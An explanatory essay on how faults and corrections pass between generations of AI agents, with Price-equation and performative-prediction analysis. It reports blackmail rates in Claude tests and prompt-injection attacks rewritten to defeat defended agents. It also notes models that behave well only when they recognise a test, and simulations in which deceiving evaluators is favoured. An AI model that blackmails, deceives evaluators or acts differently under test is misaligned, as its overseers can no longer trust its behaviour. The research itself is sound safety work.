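Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, can carry faults between models that share no weights. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests. When another model chose the examples, bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the company's existing preference model, a kind of reward model, chose them, the training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at distinguishing appropriate behaviour in these situations. A new model trained against the same preference model could acquire the same weakness.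 If the developer repaired the preference model, every later model trained with it could benefit.

How well correction data works depends partly on which model writes it. For one dataset of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, Anthropic chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the bad behaviour. Sonnet drafted the answers, then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Training on the rewritten answers reduced bad behaviour to about 1%. Without the rewriting step it was 19%, so the first drafts alone would have corrected little of the behaviour.

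### What the public record teaches a new model

Pretraining data include what people publish about AI. A new model could be trained on reports that an AI agent running an office shop was tricked into giving away its stock. From these, it could learn either that AI shopkeepers do this or how to recognise the trick.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in situations involving deception, power-seeking and similar temptations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving badly raised this to 51%, while documents about AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9%. On questions without matching documents, the bad examples made no difference,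 but the good ones reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%.

All the models then received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already shows clearly. These results are much stronger evidence that published text can pass on good conduct than that it can pass on faults.

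The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text, with roughly 2,800 for each question that had any. A few newspaper stories about tungsten cubes would make up a far smaller share. Forethought suggests that text about a named model such as Claude could affect that model's successors more than text about AI in general, but it also says post-training might remove much of the effect.

Later models also learn from text that earlier models wrote on the web. To study this, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained 20 generations of models on a growing pool of human and model-written posts. They started each generation from a new base model in one of four families, so weights weren't passed from one generation to the next. In an experiment with tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the new posts. The damage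 grew with the models' share of posts and levelled off when that share reached about half. Political bias grew, shrank or reversed depending on the human posts in the mix. Text from one kind of website mostly affected what models wrote for that kind of site. Private bargaining rarely appears on the web, so later models may learn little about a shop assistant's faults from web text.

Published outputs can reach other companies' models too. In *Data Pollination*, Xie, Pei and colleagues (2026) give that name to the unintentional circulation of model outputs through online platforms and training data. Earlier research had found that a single line of models can lose quality and variety when it trains repeatedly on its own text. In experiments with 320 language models, Xie and colleagues found that a varied population resisted this collapse, and performance held steady or improved. In *What Happens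 When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?*, Vu et al. (2026) found that models can learn new concepts from one another but can also become more alike in performance. Neither study shows that a particular fault or correction will spread, but together they suggest that a model's bad habit could come from a competitor's model. In that case, its developer might not find the cause in its own training rewards.

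### Written rules and the habits around them

A developer's written specification can pass a correction to a model that shares neither weights nor examples with the old one. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and they found that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic can generate these documents again for any new base model, but the documents can pass on only lessons that someone has written down. If the specification for a shop's agent required it to accommodate every customer, the successor would inherit that fault.

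Companies revise these rules often but may not change them much. According to Forethought, OpenAI intends its specification to describe models up to three months ahead. But a large revision requires many teams to agree again, and the company may have built its training around the existing rules. The current rules also have the advantage that billions of conversations have already exposed many of their problems. Businesses write software that relies on a model refusing certain requests, and users get attached to a model's manner, as OpenAI found when it tried to drop GPT-4o. Customers used to generous discounts from a shop's agent may likewise object when its successor stops offering them.

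According to Forethought, developers haven't yet settled the rules for how an AI agent deals with people other than its principal. An agent like Claudius might bargain extremely hard just as easily as it gives stock away. Whatever behaviour becomes normal first could be difficult to change once people and other companies expect it.

Forethought expects developers to easily change behaviours that are noticeable and clearly defined, because they can write training examples against them. It expects abstract attitudes, and goals that require a lot of coherence, to change more slowly from one generation to the next. It argues that a model learns what kind of character it is from an enormous number of its predecessors' answers, so a few counterexamples may change one behaviour without changing the character.

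Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. However, the advice dataset looked nothing like the test, yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test, and it improved behaviour more widely. Broad attitudes may therefore be hard to change mainly because developers don't know which examples will change them. If so, the shopping assistant's successors could soon stop falling for the gym's cycle of upgrades but continue to weigh money differently from one offer to the next for much longer.

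### Three kinds of successor

How much a successor inherits depends on whether it starts from the old weights and, if it doesn't, on whether the developer reuses the correction data.

| Successor | What happens to the fault | What happens to the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained further | Remains wherever the correction did not reach | Mostly survives, though later training may weaken or exaggerate it |
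| New base, old correction data | May return from similar pretraining text, or from reused rewards and examples | Passes on what the data teach explicitly, with results that vary by base |
| New base, no correction data | Returns if its original cause is still present | Passes on only through other channels, such as public text and written rules |

The experiments did not compare these three successors directly, so the ranking is an inference. A further-trained model should carry over the most, because it starts with the explicit lessons and whatever else the old weights had learned. In the gym example, it might still accept the trick about 4% of the time. It also keeps every fault that nobody has found.

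The best evidence on training a new base model with old data comes from Tice and colleagues, who gave several bases identical post-training and found rates of bad choices ranging from 9% to 34%. The same correction data could therefore leave one new assistant accepting the gym's trick 13% of the time and another 25%. The Nemotron result is more encouraging, because direct examples taught a new base a skill that it could not learn from another model's unrelated answers. A developer should therefore keep examples of the bad trades, and not rely on a corrected model's general writing to teach a new one the same lesson.

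A new base model trained without the correction data may or may not have the fault, depending on where the fault came from. If the assistant learned from a faulty reward to accept circular upgrades, and the developer has since dropped that reward, its successor may never acquire the habit, even though no correction carried over. If the fault came from ordinary web text, a successor trained on similar text may well have it too. A developer might delete the old correction data because the current model passes every test for the fault, and then find that the next base accepts the gym's offer 40% of the time.

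## Whether a late penalty on a different model counts as selection

If a gym exploits one shopping assistant and the developer penalises another months later, the penalty could still count as selection. Later models would have to inherit enough from earlier ones, and being exploitable would have to make a model less likely to pass its habits on. Natural selection also acts across generations. Later gazelles are faster because those that escaped cheetahs had more young, which inherited some of their speed, even though the gazelles that were caught never became faster themselves.

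### What natural selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though he proposes two new formulations.

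For inheritance, Lewontin requires only a correlation between parents and offspring, which could come from culture as well as from genes. Individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. So a developer could supply the inheritance by reusing weights, training examples, reward models or written rules, and Lewontin's conditions don't limit how late a penalty may come.

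They do rule out a process with no inheritance. Lewontin describes a view of the early Earth in which complex organic molecules first formed without using any information from the molecules already there. With no reproduction or heredity, natural selection could not act on them. Training a new base model with none of the old correction data, rewards or rules is close to this case. The new assistant would be the same however many earlier ones gyms had exploited.

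The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two ways biologists and philosophers use the term. Some mean the whole cycle, including inheritance, while others mean only the step that sorts the successful from the unsuccessful. Shanahan (1990), in *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection*, argues for defining the units of selection without reference to heritability. In the narrower sense, customers who abandon an exploitable assistant are selecting against it even if no later model inherits anything. But the prediction that exploitation will make AI systems coherent is about later systems, so it depends on the whole cycle.

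### Counting change with the Price equation

George Price, a former chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in essentially this form:

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is the value of some character in a parent, such as how often an assistant accepts the gym's trick. E is an average over the parents, weighted by each parent's share of the old population, and ΔE(z) is the change in the average of z from parents to offspring. The fitness w is the share of the new population that descends from a parent, divided by that parent's share of the old population, so w averages 1. Δz is the offspring's z minus the parent's.

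Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness w and character z, which equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z). It is negative if parents with high values of z leave fewer offspring. Gardner calls this term selection and the other term transmission.

Suppose two assistants each handle half of all gym purchases. The pliable one accepts the trick 40% of the time and the wary one 10%, so the average is 25%. Some customers of the pliable assistant notice their losses and switch. In the next generation, its successor handles a quarter of purchases and the wary assistant's successor handles three quarters. Fitness is then 0.5 for the pliable assistant and 1.5 for the wary one, and the covariance is

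(0.5 × 0.5 × 40) + (0.5 × 1.5 × 10) − 25 = −7.5 percentage points.

If both successors behave exactly like their predecessors, the average falls to 17.5%.

Suppose that both successors have a new base, which would accept the trick 40% of the time if it inherited nothing, and that carry-over is 50%. The wary assistant's successor accepts the trick 25% of the time, 15 points more than its predecessor did. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.5 × 15 = 11.25 points, and the average rises to 28.75%. Exploitation became more common even though customers selected the assistant that was harder to exploit, because its successor lost half of what made it wary.

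The Price equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it holds for any two populations and cannot predict what the next generation will be like. Gardner reports that some critics consider it vacuous, like a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. For AI models, the equation is useful mainly because anyone who uses it to describe selection must say what the individuals are.

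Suppose a developer has only one assistant and retrains it until the successor accepts the trick 4% of the time instead of 40%. The single parent accounts for all the offspring, so w is 1 and the covariance is zero. The whole 36-point improvement therefore comes from transmission, and if models are the individuals, the retraining involved no selection.

### Selection among a model's answers

The same retraining counts entirely as selection if the individuals are answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning by treating each pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of the population. The fitness of a pair is its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. When the assistant improves, acceptances fall from 40% to 4% of its answers and refusals rise from 60% to 96%, so their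 fitnesses are 0.1 and 1.6. If an acceptance scores 1 and a refusal 0, the covariance is (0.4 × 0.1) − 0.4 = −0.36. An acceptance scores 1 whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the full 36-point fall.

This applies to more than one training method. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the Price equation to describe learning algorithms and natural selection in the same mathematical form. But the equation holds for any two populations of answers, so a good fit doesn't establish what caused the change. Finding the cause requires looking at what the training rewarded.

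Soubki and colleagues did this with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. They varied how often the suggestion was right from run to run. After 100 updates, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. The models whose suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time did not, and neither did models trained without suggestions. The change the researchers calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the change they measured.

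They call this trait hitchhiking. Deference to the user was never rewarded directly, but deferential answers were often correct, so deference spread with correctness. They compare it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. A penalty for wasting money could likewise change habits that the developer never considered. It might make an assistant compare offers more carefully in general, or make it refuse good upgrades.

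Selection among answers still needs variation. Soubki and colleagues also simulated a small table of possible answers and found that a trait can't become more or less common if no answer shows it. If nobody offers the assistant a cycle of upgrades during training, training can't penalise it for accepting one.

Value dynamics is the study of how a model's values change as it trains on a selection of its own answers, and experiments have followed this process through several rounds. In 2026, a researcher gave Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B either a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge chose two, and the model trained on those two. The judge was usually another model with its own preferences.

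The average value among the chosen answers predicted the model's next value well, with a mean error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.128. How far the chosen answers differed from the full six depended largely on how much the answers varied and how strongly the judge's preferences correlated with the trait. First-round measurements of the answers and the judge predicted where a run would end with a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

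In one run, the answers became so similar that the value stopped moving, and it moved again only after the researcher added answers from the base model. In another, the model came close to always taking the risky gamble, and a judge that always preferred less risk reversed the trend. These were single runs with small models, and the judges' preferences drifted as the answers changed. The experiments make it plausible that repeated retraining can work like breeding. But each round retrained the same model, so they don't show what happens when a developer starts again from a new base model.

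### How a developer's tests connect one model to the next

We can also treat habits inside the model as the individuals that training selects. The behavioural selection model, an informal framework for predicting what motivates AI systems, treats a model's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns. A cognitive pattern is a computation that affects what the model does in certain situations, for example by making it accept anything a seller describes as an upgrade. A pattern is fit if the behaviour it causes during training gives it more influence over the model's behaviour in deployment.

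In the simplest version of selection, a pattern produces an action, the action earns a reward, and the reward strengthens the pattern. This process ends when the developer releases the model, so a later penalty can count as selection only if it changes how the developer trains or chooses another model in which the same pattern might arise.

Developers do choose between models, through a process called developer iteration in the framework. They train a model, test it on material outside its training, and change the training if they dislike the results. A pattern then has to survive the tests as well as earn reward. The habit of accepting upgrades might do well with a reward model that gives high scores to agreeable answers, then fail a test in which a simulated gym offers a cycle of deals. If the developer wrote that test because a gym had exploited an earlier assistant, the earlier loss helps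 select among habits in a model that never incurred it. This can happen even if the two models share no weights, as long as both are prone to the same habit and the developer has kept the test.

Developer iteration can link a loss in one model to a change in another, but a developer that keeps adjusting the training until the model passes may end up with a model that recognises staged gym sales and behaves well only in those. Models also often finish training without trying some behaviours that the reward would have favoured or punished, so habits from pretraining survive by default. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training favours general reasoning about how to earn reward over separate habits that each earn it in one setting.

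### Weights, recipes and companies

Biologists have long argued about what selection acts on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates four questions that the debate has mixed together. Three of its terms are useful here. A replicator is something that gets copied. An interactor is something that interacts as a whole with its environment, in a way that affects how much copying happens. An evolver is what changes as a result, usually a lineage.

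A deployed model is an interactor, because the gym's sales staff talk to it. The replicators are whatever the developer copies into the next model: weights, examples, reward models, tests and rules. The series of releases, or lineage, is the evolver. Saying that selection acts on the lineage is therefore slightly misleading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has directly claimed that evolvers are units of selection. The claim makes more sense when applied to the training recipe, meaning everything a developer does to turn data into a finished model.

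There is a good case that selection acts on the recipe. Companies retire models after a year or so but keep using the recipe with small changes. When OpenAI removed the goblin reward, for example, it changed the recipe for every later model. Teams and companies use different recipes, and they copy the ones that work.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows why this long view matters. In its model, AI programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. A program's long-run success depends not only on its own fitness but also on its lineage exponent, which measures how fast its whole line of descendants grows. Fitness need not improve over time. If each program designs only one successor, every successor could be less fit than the last.

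Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness is bounded and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay just like it. A developer has a similar safeguard if it keeps a corrected model's weights and releases them again when a new model does worse, since a bad successor then loses it time but not the correction.

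Recipes go through few rounds of selection, however. Claude Opus models came out every 57 days on average in 2026, or about six generations a year. If a resistant recipe starts with a thousandth of the market and its odds (its share divided by the rest) double with every release, it needs ten releases, or about 19 months, to reach half. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that evolution by natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. In their model, this limit disappears when individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, as Lamarck believed animals did. A developer uses this Lamarckian method when it trains an assistant to refuse the trick and then builds the successor from that assistant.

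Selection could also act on companies, since a company whose models lose customers' money may fail. But there are only a few large developers, and one could grow or shrink for many reasons unrelated to gym memberships. The losses also fall mainly on customers, who may not notice them.

### Pliable models may sell

All of this assumes that exploitable models leave fewer successors. Gardner shows that the selection term can also be written as β × Var(z), where Var(z) is the variance of the character and β is the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to the character. In the example with two assistants, the variance is 225 and β is −1/30, which gives −7.5 again. If customers preferred the pliable assistant, β would be positive, and selection would make the next generation easier to exploit.

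In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich identify consumer preferences as the main selective pressure in a market. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that a system that fails to do what people want will be "severely unfit and soon die out". That is plausible when people can see the failure. But users liked the flattering GPT-4o, and participants in Anthropic's market experiment could not reliably tell that a weaker agent had cost them money. β may have been positive for flattery and was probably close to zero for poor bargaining.

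Tests have a similar weakness if they measure the wrong thing. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models in which each belief had a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores contributed more to the next generation. When score and value were uncorrelated, a quarter of the possible beliefs were harmful but scored well, and selection raised their share to about 35%. These beliefs disappeared when score and value were perfectly correlated. In the most elaborate simulations, only the combination of improving evaluators, changing tests and models that could acquire new beliefs significantly reduced deception without lowering test scores.

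Harris reaches the related conclusion that if deceiving human judges adds to a program's success on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both deception and ability. He suggests basing success on objective criteria instead. For a shop's agent, that would mean checking the accounts as well as the customers' ratings.

### Redesign and foresight

One might object that none of this is selection in any interesting sense, because engineers redesign the model. Boudry and Friederich argue carefully that such processes are only marginally Darwinian. In typical natural selection, variation is mostly small and undirected, and offspring inherit from one or two parents. GPT-5 did not arise this way, from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing with one another. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, borrow from competitors and sometimes replace a design completely.

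They also accept that such a process can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, which don't specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting. Dog breeding satisfies them. So a process can involve both redesign and selection, and the more useful question is what difference the designers make. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and that the result depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry repeats in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

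The same reply applies to coherence. If developers decide what to copy, exploitation leads to coherence only where they want coherence or something that requires it. They may also foresee a fault and remove it without waiting for anyone to exploit it, as when OpenAI trained its Atlas browser agent against attacks it had staged itself.

But foresight covers only what somebody has thought of. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders work towards a plan, from unconscious selection, in which they keep the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. OpenAI's goblins were a result of unconscious selection. Lo and Zhao show that when a system evaluates improvements against the wrong target, searching harder only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. In their model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Actual losses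 may therefore matter most where the developer's own tests are wrong.

This would change if AI systems began copying themselves without human control. Boudry and Friederich compare that to domestic animals going feral, and agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous. An agent that paid for its own servers would then leave fewer copies of itself if it lost its money to a money pump.

### A coherent business with an incoherent model

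Coherence may also develop outside the model. To run a shop at a profit, for example, the operation as a whole must avoid undoing its own work, but not every part has to. If the shop's agent would accept a circular series of trades, but the accounting software blocks any trade that returns the shop to an earlier position with less money, nobody can drain the shop's money through such trades. Anthropic's office shop improved partly in this way, through procedures and better records.

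Pressure on the business and pressure on the model can even oppose each other. Lewontin describes a red mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles multiply at the expense of normal ones inside a cell, while a fungus with only abnormal particles dies. The two pressures balance, so the mixture persists. Similarly, training on customers' ratings could make a shop's agent give generous answers more often, while shops with very generous agents go out of business. The remaining agents might still be fairly easy to exploit.

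This is probably the best description of many current deployments, but it gives limited support to the original argument. Writers who expect coherent AI to resist being stopped worry about what the model itself will pursue. If the coherence comes from the owner's software and procedures, the owner can change them, and they don't go with the model when it moves to another business.

### A toy model of delay and carry-over

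A simple calculation, invented here for illustration, can separate the effect of delay from that of lost inheritance. Let x be a model's exploitability, measured as how often it accepts the gym's trick, and let b be the rate in a fresh model that nobody has corrected. The developer removes a share r of the fault, and the successor keeps a share h of the corrected disposition. The rest comes from the fresh base:

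x(next) = h(1 − r)x + (1 − h)b.

Exploitability stops changing when x(next) equals x, which happens at

x = (1 − h)b / (1 − h(1 − r)).

When r is 0.4, this is 0.22b if h is 0.9, 0.71b if h is 0.5, and b if h is zero. If the fresh rate b is 40%, the assistants would settle at about 9%, 29% and 40%.

To add a delay, suppose the developer bases the size of each correction on the fault in the previous generation. The term rx becomes r times the previous generation's x. The resting point stays the same, because at rest both generations have the same x. The table shows the acceptance rate in per cent, with r at 0.4. In the delayed case, no correction is available for the first successor.

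| Release | h = 0.9, no delay | h = 0.9, one release late | h = 0.5, no delay | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 25.6 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 28.7 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| Long run | 8.7 | 8.7 | 28.6 | 40.0 |

The late correction overshoots to 5% because the developer is still responding to the larger fault in an older model. The rate then rises to about 9% and settles after smaller and smaller swings. If the correction is two or more releases late, the formula takes the rate below zero, which in practice would mean an assistant that refuses good upgrades too. At five releases late, the swings grow. A developer can avoid the overshoot by testing the current model and correcting only the fault that remains, in which case the delay only postpones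 the improvement.

Lost carry-over has no such remedy. With a carry-over (h) of 0.5, a developer that removes the entire fault from every model still ends up with successors that accept the trick 20% of the time. That is more than twice the rate for a developer that removes only 40% of the fault but has a carry-over of 0.9. Keeping the correction data and tests may therefore matter more than making each correction thorough.

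The formula assumes that b, h and r stay the same across generations, that gyms keep using the same trick instead of looking for a new one, and that a fault remains the same fault from one model to the next. But a new base model might refuse the gym's cycle of upgrades and accept a similar cycle of phone contracts. The developer would then record a fall in x, although customers might be losing as much as before.

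## What happens when exploiters adapt between retrainings

A gym whose trick stops working will usually look for another, so each release changes what exploiters try. The developer trains the next model on attempts to exploit the last one, but by the time that model comes out, the gyms are ready to probe it for other weaknesses.

Exploiters may not have to change much. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote by hand 48 prompt injection attacks from AgentDojo, a common test for AI agents. They kept each attacker's goal, the place where the agent would read the hidden text and the tool it was meant to misuse, but made the request part of a plausible task, so that the agent went wrong only several steps later. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a separate guardrail.

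### Training on data that the last model shaped

The theory of performative prediction describes what happens when a model influences the data for its own retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A shopping assistant has a similar effect on gyms, whose offers depend on which ones the assistant accepts.

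Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. Repeated retraining replaces θ with the weights that have the lowest average loss on data from D(θ). The new model leads to a new distribution, and the developer trains again. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already has the lowest possible average loss on the data it leads to.

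Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. If the weights move by a distance of 1, the distribution moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights or the data change.
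- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature. The loss must curve upwards at least this much in every direction, like a bowl.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the weights differ by 1, the data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, that change moves its lowest point by at most εβ/γ. So if ε is smaller than γ/β, the distance shrinks every round and retraining converges to a single stable point.

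Suppose β/γ is 2 and ε is 0.3. The factor is then 0.6, so after five rounds at most 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the original distance remains. With a new release every 60 days, roughly the interval between Claude Opus models in 2026, five rounds take 300 days.

If the gyms respond twice as strongly, so that ε is 0.6, the factor becomes 1.2 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. The bound allows the distance to grow to about 2.5 times its original size in five rounds. The distance might still shrink, since 1.2 is only an upper limit, but Perdomo and colleagues show that no weaker condition guarantees convergence in general. In one of their examples, β equals γ and each round multiplies the distance by exactly ε. If ε is 1.2, a model that starts 5 units from the stable point is 12.4 units away after five rounds, and retraining it more often would make it diverge sooner.

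### What the convergence theorem leaves out

Language models do not meet the convexity assumption, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the three assumptions fails.

Retraining can still work. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants could alter three of the ten facts it used to score them. When the lender updated its model by a single gradient step per round, the model converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the settings met the theoretical condition for that method, and diverged at high ones. But the lender used logistic regression with a strongly convex loss, which is far simpler than a language model.

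*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its weights. This approach suits exploitation better because a gym sees the assistant's behavior but not its weights. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the study of repeated retraining to language-model systems that help produce their own training data. Applying either paper to a commercial assistant would still require an estimate of how strongly exploiters react to a new release.

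Even when retraining converges, the stable point may not be the best model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts the flip of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a fixed bias of 0.2 and an ε of 0.2, retraining settles on a parameter of 0.25, although 0.33 would give a lower loss. A prediction further from 50% would make the coin more predictable, but retraining doesn't account for this effect because it treats the latest data as given.

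A stable model can also be incoherent. Suppose the assistant's acceptance rate for the cycle of upgrades falls to 5%, and gyms give up because the trick no longer pays for the staff's time. The new data then contain no attempts, so they provide no signal that would change how the assistant responds. It stays exploitable by anyone patient enough to try twenty times. If the developer trains on customers' ratings, the stable model could even be one that gives every customer a discount.

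Retraining is also harder when some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan, and an assistant's owner learns what an offer was worth only if the assistant accepts it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a fixed threshold decides which outcomes become visible, retraining can fail to reach stability and can produce a model arbitrarily far from one trained on all the outcomes. The paper proposes training on a cautious upper bound for the missing losses, which brings the model to within a limited distance of the true stable point.

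### A part of the signal that exploiters cannot move

More recent theory is more hopeful about strong reactions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model at all. Suppose an assistant predicts how much a typical offer is worth to its owner, and sellers send worse offers to an assistant that expects more of them. In a simple version of Hardt's model, each retraining gives

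next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ),

where s is the stable part of the value, b is the strength of the sellers' reaction and δ is a penalty that the developer puts on large predictions, known as regularisation. Retraining converges only if the size of b is less than 1 + δ.

If s is $10 and b is −1.2, an assistant that starts by predicting $0 receives offers worth $10 on average. The retrained assistant predicts $10, so sellers send offers that lose its owner $2. The next one predicts −$2 and receives offers worth $12.40, and the swings keep growing. If the developer sets δ to 1, the predictions go from $0 to $5, $2, $3.80 and $2.72 and settle at about $3.13, even though the sellers are just as reactive as before.

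The regularisation penalty also makes the assistant undervalue offers by almost a third, since the only stable prediction without it would be $4.55. Hardt claims that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, meaning how the alternatives rank, and not its absolute size. Recovering the ranking helps coherence less than it might seem to, because Hardt's model gives every item a single number, which already rules out cyclic preferences.

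Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn from a mixture of real data and their predecessors' text. If a tenth of each new training set is real, every round leaves 90% of the previous distance from the real distribution, so it takes 22 rounds to bring the distance below 10% of its initial value. If the developer instead keeps all the data in one growing pool and adds real and generated text in the same proportions, progress slows. In the long run, ten times as many rounds remove only about a fifth of the remaining distance.

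All of this depends on data that exploiters can't influence, such as the owner's accounts. They may be able to influence customers' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work by Wei and Zhang on models that retrain on the outputs people choose to keep. When some people choose carelessly or manipulate the process, the model can drift systematically away from what users really want. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites a similar finding for language models, in which feedback from deployment amplified a bias in preferences from one retraining to the next.

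### What a delay costs

Performative prediction measures time in rounds of retraining and does not account for delays in the data. Research on online learning measures the effect of delay through regret, the amount by which a learner's total reward falls short of what the best single policy would have received in hindsight. Without a delay, a good algorithm can typically keep its regret over n rounds to about √n, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

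Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when the result of each decision arrives τ rounds late. If an algorithm's regret without delay is at most f(n), they can build one whose regret with a constant delay is at most

(τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1)).

When f(n) is √n, the bound becomes √(τ + 1) × √n, so the delay multiplies it by roughly √τ. The method runs τ + 1 copies of the original algorithm in rotation. Each copy receives the result of its last decision before its next turn, but it learns from only one round in every τ + 1.

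If each round is a day and the lag is 210 days, the multiplier is √211, or about 14.5. The bound for 1,000 days rises from about 32 to 459, where 1 is the most the assistant can lose in a day. An opponent can force this kind of loss by changing tactics once every 211 days, because the developer learns how the first day of a tactic went only after the gyms have moved on to the next one.

The matching lower bound assumes a fixed delay and full information, meaning the learner eventually finds out how every policy would have performed. A developer usually sees only the deals its assistant made, and Joulani and colleagues do not know whether the bound is tight in that case. Their result also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the learner's decisions, which is doubtful for exploitation because some bad deals take much longer to notice than others.

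A stationary fault causes far less loss. Yudkowsky's circuit of apples and oranges, for example, may come up by chance at the same rate every month, with nobody trying to exploit it. If the outcomes keep coming from the same distribution, a constant delay τ adds a loss roughly proportional to τ, and this loss does not grow with the number of rounds. Against an opponent who keeps changing tricks, the delay adds a further loss for every new trick.

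### Who adapts faster

Most commercial developers retrain their models more slowly than exploiters adapt, since exploiters can try a new approach in an afternoon. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that the best strategy for each side depends on their relative speed. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past that filter. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they do better to anticipate how the filter will change in response to their emails.

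In both cases the slower side leads, meaning that it has to choose an action knowing that the other will adapt to it. A developer that releases a model every two months should therefore prefer the model that will lose least after gyms have adapted to it over the one that would have lost least to their earlier tricks. This is Perdomo and colleagues' best model, which ordinary retraining does not generally find. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow decision-maker can reach it with fairly simple learning rules, but only under regularity conditions and by trying different models and observing how people respond to each.

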